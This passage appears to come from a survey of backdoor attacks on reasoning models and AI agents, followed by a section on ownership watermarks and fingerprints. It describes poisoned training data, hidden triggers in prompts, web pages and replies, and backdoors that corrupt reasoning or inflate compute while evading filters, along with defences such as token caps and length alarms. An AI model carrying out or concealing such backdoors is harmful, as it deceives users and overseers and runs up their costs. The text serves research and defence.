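SABER's attack still succeeded on 13 of 21 HumanEval prompts (61.90%) after a filter called ONION removed words that made the prompts less fluent, down from 17 without the filter. The abstract describes SABER as "bypassing 61.90% of automated detection", but the figure is the attack success rate after filtering. The paper's text and table give different rates for this test, so the filter's exact effect is uncertain.

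Jin and colleagues also asked three graduate students who knew Python to pick out poisoned examples. The students found 3.17% of SABER's, which use emphasis marks as the trigger, compared with 85.71% and 100% for two older attacks that insert a meaningless string. But they were looking for a trigger in training examples, not reviewing a finished program. A programmer who tested the code on one short list would probably notice that it returned the wrong item.

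### Triggers spread across an agent's steps

An AI agent repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. Text from web pages, files and tools therefore enters the model's context alongside the user's request, and any of it can carry a trigger.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, built a backdoor that needs several triggers in a fixed order. They trained agents for a simulated online shop to buy the most expensive item when the backdoor is activated. A rare string in the user's instruction starts the chain and leads the agent to a particular page. Text on that page is the next trigger, which leads to another page and another trigger. If a trigger is missing or out of order, the agent returns to normal behaviour. Training included examples of broken chains so that the agent would learn to do this.

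With all the triggers in place, four text-based models took the harmful action 95% to 100% of the time at each of three steps. Llama 3.1 8B was the least reliable, at 99%, 98% and 95%. If its failures were independent, it would complete the whole chain about 92% of the time. Incomplete chains almost never set off the behaviour, and the highest false trigger rate in the text models was 4%. The attack also worked on a model that reads images, although the paper reports two different success rates for its third step, 100% and 75%.

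Qiu and colleagues also make the more surprising claim that the backdoor improved agents' performance on ordinary tasks. AgentLM, a model already trained for this kind of shopping task, completed 38% of ordinary tasks before any further training, 56% after training on clean examples and 68% after training with the backdoor. But Qwen3 8B reached 18% with clean training and only 10% with the backdoor. The improvement probably came from the broken-chain examples, which teach an agent to back out when something unexpected happens. A fair test would require training a model on those examples without any harmful ones, but the study compared the backdoored agents only with the original models and with ones trained on clean data. Good performance on ordinary tasks is not evidence that an agent has no backdoor.

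The user's instruction still has to contain the first trigger, so the attack only partly evades a filter on user input. It gives the attacker control over a long task but depends on pages the attacker has explored in advance. Matsuoka found no public case outside the laboratory, up to August 2026, in which a dormant rule, a trigger and an agent's permissions had combined to cause destruction across many systems, although most of the individual parts have been demonstrated.

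### Triggers that the model writes in its reply

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (October 2026) moved the trigger into the model's own earlier reply. The attacker first poisons the data used to fine-tune the model. Later, a user asks a harmless question whose natural answer contains the trigger, a certain uncommon word. If a harmful request follows that answer, the model complies instead of refusing. Neither of the user's messages contains the trigger.

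This resembles a latent trigger because the model produces the signal itself, but the signal is in a visible reply instead of a reasoning trace and takes effect one turn later.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1. When they poisoned 5% of the training examples, the attack success rate ranged from 84% for DeepSeek-R1 to 100% for Mistral and Gemma. As with DarkMind, this rate counts only conversations in which the trigger word appeared. At that level of poisoning, Gemma produced the word in 22% of conversations and Llama 2 in 60%, so the attack worked in about 22% and 56% of all conversations, respectively. The researchers deliberately used opening questions that were less likely to elicit the word so that they could also study conversations without it, and they report that better questions elicit it almost every time. An attacker who chooses the opening question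 would therefore succeed much more often than 22% of the time, but a conversation started by a stranger would rarely set off the backdoor.

When the opening question failed to produce the word, the models usually refused the harmful request, but Gemma complied about 17% of the time at the lowest level of poisoning. After an unrelated opening, all four models refused at least 96% of the time. So the word has a strong effect on compliance, but compliance depends on it less strictly than the paper suggests.

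The researchers measured the trigger word's effect inside the model using the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when the model is about to refuse. They gave 100 pairs of conversations to Llama 2, with each pair differing by one word in the earlier reply. The trigger lowered the refusal signal in 95 of the pairs, from an average of 71.0 to 67.9. The drop is consistent but small, and it doesn't show that the weaker signal causes the model to comply.

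Four existing defences, three of which work on the text of the input, left attack success rates of 71% to 100%. All the experiments used two-turn conversations with the trigger in the reply just before the harmful request, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts in a longer conversation.

### Activation by repeated exposure

Imu and colleagues, also in October 2026, designed a backdoor that gets worse with use. It moves through four stages:

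1. The reasoning and the answer are both correct.
2. The reasoning leaves out a necessary step, but the answer is correct.
3. The reasoning contains an error, but the answer is still correct.
4. The reasoning and the answer are both wrong.

The triggers are ordinary words that a user might include in a request. A small program outside the model, the stage controller, counts how many different triggers have appeared so far. When a request contains a new one, the controller adds an invisible token to the model's input that indicates which stage to act out. The model has learned a response to each of the four tokens but does not count the triggers itself.

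That makes the attack less remarkable than it sounds when described as a slowly spreading corruption. The attacker must control both the model's training and the software that passes requests to it, and someone with that much control has simpler ways to spoil an answer. A defender who inspects the complete input, including hidden tokens, can also see the signal.

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of reasoning questions. The intended behaviour was the most common one in all 36 combinations of model, question set and stage. At stage three, where the models were meant to write faulty reasoning but still give the right answer, average success ranged from 78% to 93%. In those responses, the written error can't have led to the answer. Someone who checked only the answers would notice nothing wrong before stage four.

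Judging from the percentages, each combination was probably tested on about 30 questions in two of the sets and 70 in the other, so small differences mean little. The subtler stages also transferred poorly to a kind of question the models hadn't been trained for. On those questions, stage two worked between 7% and 49% of the time, while stage four mostly remained above 75%.

### How the attacks compare

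DarkMind is the only one of these attacks that places the trigger in the reasoning trace and the only one that requires no training, though researchers often present them all as attacks on reasoning. In most of the others, at least part of the trigger appears in the user's latest message, where a filter could in principle find it. Detecting answer-side triggers requires a filter that reads the whole conversation, and even that filter is unlikely to flag an ordinary word.

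| Attack | Where the trigger is | What the attacker needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agents | The prompt | Control of training | Insecure code or a hostile reply |
| DarkMind | The model's reasoning trace | Control of a customised assistant's hidden instructions | An altered or added step and a wrong answer |
| ShadowCoT | The user's question | Control of the weights and apparently of the software that runs the model | Fluent but faulty reasoning and a wrong answer |
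| SABER | The user's prompt | Poisoned training data for the model that writes the reasoning | A reversed comparison, which carries over into the code |
| Chain-of-Trigger | The user's instruction, then pages the agent visits, in order | Control of training and a way to alter the instruction | The agent pursues the attacker's goal |
| Answer-side trigger | The model's earlier reply | Poisoned fine-tuning data and a suitable opening question | The model complies with a harmful request |
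| Gradual activation | Words across several requests, which a controller turns into a hidden token | Control of training and of the software that handles input | Reasoning deteriorates before the answer does |

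## Triggers that shorten or lengthen reasoning, 2025

Most of the backdoors described so far make a model give a wrong answer or take a harmful action. In 2025, researchers also built backdoors that control how much a model writes before it answers.

### Why length became a target

Longer reasoning traces often give better answers, but they take more time and cost more to run. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Marco-o1, a small open reasoning model, scored 17% higher than the model its developers started from, but wrote 2.66 times as many tokens and took about four times as long.

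More reasoning doesn't always help. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models at set reasoning lengths of up to 16,000 tokens. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, further reasoning changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and easy problems reached that point sooner. Models also waste tokens when no one is attacking them. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), they may write long and repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3, which makes a deliberate attack somewhat harder to notice.

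### BoT: skipping the reasoning

The BoT attack, short for "Break CoT", appeared in February 2025. The attacker fine-tunes an open reasoning model and could then republish it as an improved version. Some training examples pair an ordinary question with full reasoning. Others add the trigger to the question and give only the answer. The trigger is either a string of random tokens or an everyday phrase.

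Zhu and colleagues tested five open models: three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Marco-o1 and QwQ-32B. With the everyday phrase as the trigger, 93% to 100% of responses had an empty reasoning section. Asking the models to answer without thinking worked 56% of the time on Marco-o1 and never on the other four. Without the trigger, the backdoored models still reasoned on at least 96% of questions. The smallest DeepSeek model averaged 1,487 tokens without the trigger and 18 with it.

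The table shows the accuracy of three backdoored models without and with the trigger. MGSM contains grade-school maths problems and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | MGSM | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 94.0% → 15.2% | 93.0% → 25.0% | 53.3% → 16.7% | 32.1% → 12.5% |
| Marco-o1 | 80.4% → 28.8% | 89.0% → 23.8% | 16.7% → 10.0% | 23.2% → 7.1% |
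| QwQ-32B | 94.4% → 39.2% | 87.0% → 35.8% | 33.3% → 10.0% | 37.5% → 14.3% |

Clean accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the untampered models. QwQ's accuracy fell the most, from 50.0% to 33.3% on the AIME, but that exam has only 30 problems.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls more on harder tasks. When they sorted maths problems into four levels of difficulty, the DeepSeek model lost 3.2% of its accuracy on the easiest level and 82.7% on the hardest. The benchmark scores don't follow that pattern, since the same model kept less than a sixth of its accuracy on grade-school maths but almost a third on the much harder AIME.

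A model may still reason when its reasoning section is empty. One version of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model left the section empty in 99.8% of triggered responses but still wrote 641 tokens on average, so it may have moved some of its reasoning into the answer.

The ONION filter caught the everyday trigger phrase only 7% of the time, and retraining on 50 clean examples did not remove the backdoor. Hu and colleagues add that defences which inspect the reasoning trace fail because there is no trace to inspect. However, a missing trace is easy to spot. A program that counts tokens could flag a reasoning model that answers a competition problem in 18 tokens, though this would work less well on a model that normally skips its reasoning on easy questions.

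### BadReasoner: a trigger with adjustable strength

*BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, July 2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model reason for longer. The trigger is a word that the attacker can repeat, and the number of repetitions sets the strength of the effect. The attacker publishes the model, waits for a company to deploy it, and then sends questions containing the trigger to run up the company's costs.

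To create the training data, a teacher model adds a set number of refinement steps after a correct solution. If the solution is 27 × 2 = 54, the teacher might add the check 54 ÷ 2 = 27 at strength one, and also 27 + 27 = 54 at strength two. The same question appears at each strength, so the examples differ mainly in how many trigger words and extra steps they contain, and the model learns to match the two numbers. Models trained on strengths one to three wrote even longer traces at strength four, which suggests that they had learned a general rule.

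The study tested the same five models as BoT on three sets of questions. Traces at strength one were roughly 2 to 4 times as long as those from models fine-tuned on clean data, and traces at strength two were 3 to 5 times as long. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 254 tokens without the trigger, 704 at strength one and 859 at strength two, so the second repetition added about a third as much as the first.

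Even the longest of these traces are short for a reasoning model. Most of the training examples had fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning, and after fine-tuning on them the clean models wrote only about 50 to 290 tokens. The clean 7-billion-parameter model solved 38% of the MATH-500 sample, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 93% for the original model on the full set. The trigger may therefore have partly restored reasoning that the fine-tuning had suppressed. That would explain why the backdoored model's accuracy rose from 45% without the trigger to 61% and then 64%. Yi and colleagues also credit the extra reasoning for such gains, which would mean that some of the extra tokens were useful. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can control reasoning length, but weaker evidence of harm, because it doesn't show what the trigger would do to a model that already writes thousands of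 tokens.

A few dozen poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor. Telling the 7-billion-parameter model to be concise had little effect. On GSM8K, it still wrote 325 tokens at strength one and 386 at strength two, compared with 139 without the trigger. Retraining on 100 clean examples didn't remove the backdoor either.

### BadThink: much longer traces

*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) appeared in November 2025 and at the AAAI conference in 2026. The attacker controls only part of the fine-tuning data. The trigger resembles an ordinary request to work carefully but has unusually formal wording. In the poisoned examples, a long, general passage comes before the correct solution. This passage has to sound like reasoning without contributing a step to the solution. A separate model writes several versions of it, scores them for fluency and similarity to real traces, and uses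 the best to write the next round.

An attack counted as successful if the trace was more than twice its clean length. The success rate was 100% in 23 of 24 combinations of model, question set and passage length, and 95% in the other. Traces became 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues suggest that the increase was larger on GSM8K because its short questions lead to more open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the attack adds a passage of similar length each time, which lengthens a short trace by a larger factor.

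The attack is meant to leave answers unchanged. It nearly did so on the two largest models, where accuracy changed by less than eight points. On one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K changed by 86 points. By the paper's formula this was a rise, but it was almost certainly a fall, because a rise would mean the untampered model got nearly every grade-school problem wrong. Each test also used only 15 questions, so a single answer could change accuracy by almost seven points, and the researchers removed outliers and degenerate traces. The claim that the attack preserves answers is plausible for the larger models but not for all the smaller ones.

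### Comparison with decoy text

An attacker can also make a model overthink without a backdoor. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid a puzzle in a web page or file that the model would read, along with a reason to solve it before answering. Puzzles with many small steps that the model could check worked best. Sudokus took about 21,000 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took about 8,900. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, a hidden puzzle increased o1's reasoning 46-fold, from 160 tokens to 7,440, and every answer was still correct.

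Liu and colleagues compared the two attacks on the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using the same maths problems. The BadThink backdoor produced traces more than twice the clean median length in 94% of runs, compared with 20% for OverThink. BadThink was clearly more reliable here, but the test probably understates what OverThink can do. Doubling a 160-token trace is much easier than doubling a long maths solution, and Kumar and colleagues designed OverThink mainly for documents that a model retrieves.

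BadThink's attacker has to tamper with the training data, while OverThink's needs to control only a page that the model will read. Newer models haven't become more resistant to decoys. In later tests by Kumar and colleagues, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for the older Claude 3.7.

### What the extra tokens cost

On a 32-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues estimate that a normal response takes about 300 tokens and 5 to 10 seconds. A triggered one takes about 10,000 tokens and 3 to 5 minutes. If a share s of queries contains the trigger and each triggered response costs k times as much as a normal one, the total cost is multiplied by

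1 + s(k − 1)

Here k is about 33. The table applies this to a million queries at two prices from Kumar and colleagues, $10 per million tokens for GPT-5 and $50 for Fable 5. Neither model has this backdoor, so the prices only illustrate the scale.

| Share of queries with the trigger | Average tokens per response | Cost at $10 | Cost at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| 1% | 397 | $3,970 | $19,850 |
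| 5% | 785 | $7,850 | $39,250 |
| 10% | 1,270 | $12,700 | $63,500 |

The bill doubles when about 3% of queries contain the trigger. With BadReasoner, a triggered response might cost 3.5 times as much as a normal one, so 40% of queries would need to contain the trigger to double the bill. People on free or flat-rate plans wouldn't see the extra charge because the service pays it, but would probably notice a wait of several minutes.

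### Why checking the content misses the attack

A monitor that measures only answer quality may miss an attack that increases computation, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*.

Checking each step's logic doesn't help much either. If a trace calculates 27 × 2 = 54, then confirms it by addition and again by division, every step is correct. BadThink's added passage contains hardly any claims to check. TraceGuard, a trace auditor, excludes attacks that only increase computation. An auditor could instead check whether each step contributes anything, but a careful model also rechecks its work and sometimes finds a mistake that way.

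### Token budgets and length alarms

A hard limit on output tokens is the most dependable way to contain the extra computation, and it doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. As Gu and colleagues explain, each token a model writes takes one step of computation, so the limit also caps the work of generating the response.

A token limit is hard to set. A cap of 7,000 tokens would still allow a 300-token response to grow 23-fold, but a cap of 2,000 would cut off many legitimate traces, since the original 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged nearly 2,000 tokens on ordinary questions in the BoT study.

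With a cap, an attack that lengthens reasoning can also lower accuracy. BadThink puts its padding before the solution, so a model that reaches the limit may not have started on the problem. If the software then forces it to answer, it has to guess, much as a BoT model does. BadReasoner adds its extra steps after the solution, so cutting them off should do little harm.

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) describes adaptive methods, some of which interrupt a model to check whether it already has an answer. Because of the same difference, these methods should work better against BadReasoner than against BadThink, though neither attack's developers tested this.

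In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model's attention patterns to distinguish useful reflection from excessive reflection and endless loops. Their detector classified reasoning correctly about 90% of the time across five models, and correcting the abnormal patterns reduced the average rate of looping from 37% to 27%. But the tests used prompts that provoke runaway reasoning, not backdoors, and fluent padding learned in training may look different inside the model. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

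A length alarm uses only token counts to compare each response with the usual length for similar questions. It would easily catch a 33-fold increase, but an increase of two to four times is harder to separate from normal variation, and an attacker can choose to stay in that range. With a shorter passage, BadThink made GSM8K traces only about four times as long and still met its own test for success every time.

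*Inducing Overthink* (2026) argues that existing detectors, which count requests or set length thresholds, overlook inflated reasoning because it can occur with questions of normal length and meaning. Defenders therefore have good reason not to rely on inspecting the question, but they can still flag unusually long traces. They can then paraphrase the question, run it again and compare the two traces, as Liu and colleagues recommend. If the trace returns to its normal length, the original wording probably contained a trigger. Flagging unusually short traces as well could catch BoT.

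## Triggers used as ownership marks, from 2025

An owner can plant a backdoor in their own model as a mark and later use it to recognise a stolen copy. Researchers worked out how to do this for image classifiers in 2018. Since 2025, several groups have tried to put the mark in a model's reasoning.

### A backdoor held by the owner

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". They then trained a classifier on these secret images along with its normal training data. The marked model still classified ordinary images normally but gave the secret ones their random labels.

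This is technically a backdoor, with the secret images as its triggers, but the owner controls it and the thief doesn't know about it. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the 100 images and counts how many of the random labels it returns. Marked models returned all 100, while unmarked models returned seven with ten categories, one with a hundred and none with a thousand, which is close to guessing. The mark changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point.

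A match proves nothing if the owner could have chosen the images after seeing the model, because anyone can show random pictures to someone else's model, write down its answers and present the list as a secret key. Adi and colleagues therefore require the owner to publish a cryptographic commitment before any dispute. The commitment hides the images and labels from everyone else and prevents the owner from changing them later. Revealing them to prove ownership could let a thief retrain the model to remove the mark, but the risk is small if only a judge sees them. For repeated public checks, they outline a proof of the match that reveals about half of the images and keeps the rest secret.

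The mark survived fine-tuning well if the model had learned it from the start. Adi and colleagues assumed a thief with as much data and training time as the owner, and the match rate stayed about the same under four kinds of fine-tuning. Marks added to a finished model were easier to remove. Adapting a model to a new set of images weakened the mark more. Two models then returned 72 and 62 of the 100 secret labels, and a third, which had started with a thousand categories, returned 24, still far more than expected by chance.

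### Watermarks and fingerprints

The secret images are a watermark because the owner added them deliberately. A fingerprint is any trait that identifies a particular model, but researchers usually reserve the word for traits the model already has. *AdaptPrint* (2026) makes this distinction, and *FLIPS* (2026) describes fingerprinting as forensic work with nothing embedded beforehand. An owner can therefore fingerprint a model that is already public, but can't choose a trait that no other model shares.

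Method names don't always follow this distinction. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) points out that some methods presented as fingerprinting change how the model is trained, which makes them watermarks. One example is Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains a language model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt.

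Secret answers often disappear when someone modifies the model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested Instructional Fingerprinting and a similar method, Chain & Hash, on 48 modified versions of models from six families. The secret answer came back only 52.1% of the time with Instructional Fingerprinting and 58.3% with Chain & Hash. *SEAL* (2025) describes such marks as exceptions to what the model has learned, so they stand out from its normal behaviour. Most of the methods below make the mark part of the model's reasoning, in the hope that it will be harder to notice and remove.

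### CoTGuard: a style of reasoning as the mark

CoTGuard, from May 2025, is meant for systems in which several agents solve a problem together and pass their reasoning to one another. An outsider could copy those traces and reuse them. Wen and colleagues mark the traces by giving them a recognisable style:

1. The owner chooses a key, which is a short description of a way of explaining things, and notes the type of task, such as arithmetic or planning.
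2. A fixed function turns the key and the task type into a style instruction.
3. The owner adds this instruction to the agent's prompt. The agent solves the problem in that style and hands its reasoning to the next agent, which may pick up the style too.
4. Later, a detector compares each step of an outside trace with every style instruction on file. It adds up the similarity scores and scales the total to between 0 and 1. A total above a chosen threshold counts as reuse.

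For the stall that sells 27 apples at £2 each, an unmarked agent might write only 27 × 2 = 54. An agent told to explain like a teacher might first remind the reader that each apple brings in £2, then do the same multiplication.

It is less clear what CoTGuard protects. The paper's abstract describes agents that reproduce copyrighted content, but the detector searches only for the owner's style, so an agent could quote a whole chapter of a novel in another style without being detected. It is also unclear how far the style spreads by itself, because one part of the appendix gives every agent its own style instruction and another adds the instruction only to the first prompt.

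Wen and colleagues tested chains of two to four agents running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3. The style instruction lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points on any benchmark. An alternative that marks the output by changing its wording lowered it by up to 4.1 points. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates among the three models.

| Benchmark | Task | Detection rate with no mark | Detection rate with CoTGuard |
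|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Maths | 57.3–62.0% | 73.6–85.2% |
| MATH | Maths | 58.0–63.9% | 76.8–87.3% |
| Omni-MATH | Maths | 59.2–64.3% | 92.3–95.7% |
| PrOntoQA | Logic | 54.8–60.6% | 74.9–86.8% |
| ContextHub | Logic | 53.1–58.7% | 77.2–88.0% |
| FOLIO | Logic | 50.6–57.8% | 85.7–93.5% |
| TravelPlanner | Planning | 55.5–61.0% | 78.1–89.2% |

CoTGuard's reported detection rates are 73.6% to 95.7% for marked traces and 50.6% to 64.3% for traces with no mark to detect. The second range is most naturally read as a false alarm rate, but the paper leaves this unclear. It defines the detection rate as the percentage of triggers that successfully detect leakage, and mentions tests on clean traces without giving a false alarm rate. The figures might instead be average similarity scores, in which case they don't show how often an unmarked trace would cross the threshold.

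### What a high false alarm rate would mean

Suppose the figures are false alarms. An owner checks 1,000 outside traces, of which 100 (10%) really are copies. The detector finds 85% of the copies and wrongly flags 60% of the innocent traces. It therefore flags 85 copies and 540 innocent traces, and only 85 of the 625 flags, about 14%, are right. In general, if p is the share of traces that are copies, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

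share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A flag would raise the probability of copying only from 10% to 14%, which would not justify an accusation. The next table keeps p at 10% and d at 85%.

| False alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

Checking many traces from a suspected system would help if the false alarms were independent. Out of 50 traces, a system that hadn't copied would average 30 flags and one that had would average 42 or 43, a difference that an owner could usually see. But a system that naturally explains things like a teacher will probably do so every time, so checking more traces would make a false accusation look stronger.

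Other results in the paper raise doubts about what the detector responds to. When Wen and colleagues removed the trigger pattern, detection on GSM8K fell only from 85.1% to 77.3%. The detector is supposed to detect that pattern, so one would expect the rate to fall to the unmarked level, which was 59.1% for GPT-4o. The paper doesn't explain what the detector was still finding. Some figures also differ between the text and the tables. For GPT-4o on FOLIO, the unmarked rate is 68.1% in the text and 57.8% in the table.

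Someone who suspects a mark can weaken it. Rephrasing the stolen traces lowered detection on GSM8K from 85.2% to 81.5%, and rewriting the original query to break up the step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 68.4%. Wen and colleagues call these rates reasonably high, but they are much less impressive compared with the unmarked rate of about 59%.

The paper also includes a theorem (Theorem 1) that a detector exists whose score, when it exceeds some threshold, allows the owner to infer reuse "with high confidence". The theorem doesn't establish how often the detector would be wrong or how many copies it would miss. Even a detector that always returned zero would satisfy it, since the score would never exceed the threshold.

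CoTGuard's mark is in the prompt and the resulting text, so testing whether it survives fine-tuning or compression of a stolen model is not relevant. In 2026, researchers began studying the related problem of marks that pass from a teacher model's traces to a student model.

### R-CoT: extra checks on demand

*R-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, released April 2026) puts an ownership mark in the model by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to add unnecessary self-checks to their reasoning when a question contains a rare string. To increase costs, BadReasoner trained models to behave in much the same way, but in *R-CoT* the owner uses the trigger only to test for ownership.

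The training uses reinforcement learning and never shows the model a finished example of the extra checks. The model writes several responses to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each score is a weighted sum of four rewards: for a correct answer, for keeping the checks inside the reasoning section, for the right format and for including the checks when the trigger requires them.

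To verify ownership, the owner sends the suspect model a triggered question along with a special system prompt, the background instruction that a model receives before the user's question. The owner then looks for the extra checks in the model's reasoning section. These checks appeared in 99.8% to 100% of triggered responses and in none of the untriggered ones. The mark did not visibly reduce accuracy. On untriggered GSM8K questions, the marked Llama model scored 83.5% and the clean one 80.6%.

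The 0% false alarm rate shows only that a marked model doesn't add the checks without the trigger, so ordinary users are unlikely to notice anything. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the same test would flag unrelated models, which an owner needs to know before making an accusation. False alarms seem quite possible, because careful reasoning models often recheck their work and the special system prompt is meant to bring out the checks. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of that prompt, and an owner testing someone else's service may not be able to set the system prompt.

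Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked models on up to all of Math10K, another set of maths problems. The checks still appeared in at least 95.7% of triggered responses from Llama and 98.0% from Qwen. But Llama's accuracy on triggered questions fell from 83.8% to 64.4%, so a thief would have ended up with a much worse model. Qwen's accuracy stayed above 84%, so its result is the stronger evidence. The paper reports R-CoT's survival after mild fine-tuning as 99.8% in its comparison with other watermarks, but as about 98% in its detailed results.

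The checks still appeared more than 90% of the time when the researchers corrupted the trigger by inserting invisible characters or replacing letters with lookalikes. They didn't test whether the mark survives compressing the model, which people often do to run a large model on cheaper hardware.

### BiCoT: a mark in the internal representations

*Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BiCoT, which needs no trigger in the question. The mark affects how the model represents certain tokens of its own reasoning. Those tokens act somewhat like a latent trigger, but the response to them is not visible in the text.

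Lu and colleagues chose to hide the signal in the reasoning trace rather than the answer because the trace has more room for it. They removed tokens one at a time and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. Across three models and four sets of questions, 26.5% of final-answer tokens were critical by this measure, compared with 0.2% of reasoning tokens.

BiCoT identifies anchors, which are the reasoning tokens whose internal representations most influence the final answer. In maths problems, these are mostly digits. For example, in 27 × 2 = 54, only the digits would carry the mark.

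A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The owner picks a secret direction v. Training turns the arrows of the anchors towards v and keeps all the others at right angles to it, by minimising the average over all tokens of

m · |h − v|² + (1 − m) · (h · v)²

Here h is the token's arrow, scaled to the same length as v, and m is 1 for an anchor and 0 for any other token. Other terms in the training objective keep the model's answers close to those of the original model. Alignment with v drops sharply two tokens after an anchor. On a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment), anchors scored 0.98, the next token 0.96, the one after that 0.11, and later tokens about zero.

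An outsider can't see these arrows, but they slightly shift the model's next-token probabilities. The owner therefore asks the suspect model ordinary questions and requests the probabilities of the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The test uses 130 "sentinel" tokens especially sensitive to v. Fine-tuning or compression may have shifted all their scores, so the test first subtracts the median shift. It then checks whether the remaining pattern matches v more closely than the patterns from unmarked models do.

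BiCoT recognised the marked model every time in tests on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. SEAL, an older watermark, did equally well, although BiCoT separated marked from unmarked models by a wider margin. Judging by the percentages in the paper, each setting had about 660 tests. If unmarked models were also tested only about 660 times, a 0.1% rate would mean less than one false alarm, so the rate would have to be estimated from a fitted curve rather than counted.

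Lu and colleagues also prove that if an attack shifts every score by the same amount, the false alarm rate can't rise above the level the owner chose, because subtracting the median cancels the shift. Unlike CoTGuard's theorem, this is a real error bound. But it assumes that the scores of unmarked models follow a bell curve and that the attack shifts the sentinels and everything else in the same way, and neither assumption may hold for real modifications.

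The mark survived most of the attacks in the paper. The table shows the share of tests that identified the modified model at the same 0.1% setting.

| Change to the marked model | Recognised |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on general instructions | 99.55% |
| Full fine-tuning on GSM8K | 100% |
| Fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters | 100% |
| Simulated merging with another model | 98.33% |
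| Blocking all digits in the output | 98.48% |
| Compression to 8 bits per parameter | 94.55% |

The compression result is useful because the other reasoning-based methods have no such test. The fine-tuning results are weaker than they look because the tests used so little data. Full fine-tuning used about 80 examples and the lighter version about 60, while a company adapting a stolen model to its own product would probably use thousands. The merging test added random noise to the marked model instead of combining it with a second model.

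None of the 15 accuracy benchmarks requires worked solutions to maths problems, which is where BiCoT puts its mark and where a loss of accuracy is also most likely. The marked model scored 0.8 points lower on MMLU, a broad exam, and between 5.4 points lower and 6.1 points higher on the other 14.

A larger obstacle is that BiCoT needs token probabilities, so it can't test a service that returns only text. Lu and colleagues found that the commercial services they surveyed often return probabilities for at most 20 tokens per step, and Alibaba's returns them for five. A thief could also switch the feature off completely. Lu and colleagues argue that this would put off customers whose software relies on it, which is plausible for some businesses, but a simple chatbot could work without it.

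### CoTSRF: recognising a model by its natural reasoning

In *CoTSRF* (May 2025), Ren, Li and colleagues try to recognise a model by the way it normally reasons, without planting anything in it. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) classes the method as a behavioural fingerprint.

The owner asks the source model 50 or 100 reasoning questions, with a standard request to work step by step, and collects four answers to each. High randomness settings vary the wording, but the underlying approach should stay the same. The owner then trains a separate model, the extractor, to map each answer to a point in space. The source model's answers should be close to each other and far from other models' answers.

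A suspect model gets the same questions. The test measures the distances between pairs of the source's own answers, then the distances between the source's answers and the suspect's. If the two sets of distances have a similar distribution, the suspect is probably a copy. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. (The paper prints the decision rule backwards, with a large divergence indicating a copy, but its results follow the sensible version.)

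Ren and colleagues tested Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, all with 7 billion parameters. With 100 questions, CoTSRF recognised every copy and never confused the three models with one another. It also did well on two models that the extractor hadn't seen in training, with false alarm rates of 0% to 3%, but the margin was much smaller. With Guanaco as the source and 50 questions, the average divergence was 304 for models the extractor knew and 19 for one of the new ones, against a threshold of 8. Repeating the test on the same few models also gives little evidence of how CoTSRF would handle the hundreds of others that an owner might encounter.

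False alarms rose when the randomness settings changed. The false alarm rate for Guanaco reached 85.5% at the most extreme setting, though Ren and colleagues reasonably reply that such settings are rare because they spoil the output. The 9.5% rate for Vicuna at the lowest setting is more worrying, because many real services would use that setting. If 10% of suspect models were copies, only about half of the flags at that setting would be right.

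The fingerprint survived fine-tuning in a test on Llama 2, with 100% detection and no false alarms after 6,400 steps. The test used one model, one dataset and a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. However, the extractor learned to distinguish Vicuna from Guanaco, both fine-tuned versions of Meta's original Llama, which is some evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's reasoning enough to affect the fingerprint. Ren and colleagues didn't test compression or models above 10 billion parameters. They acknowledge that two models with the same design and training data might be impossible to distinguish.

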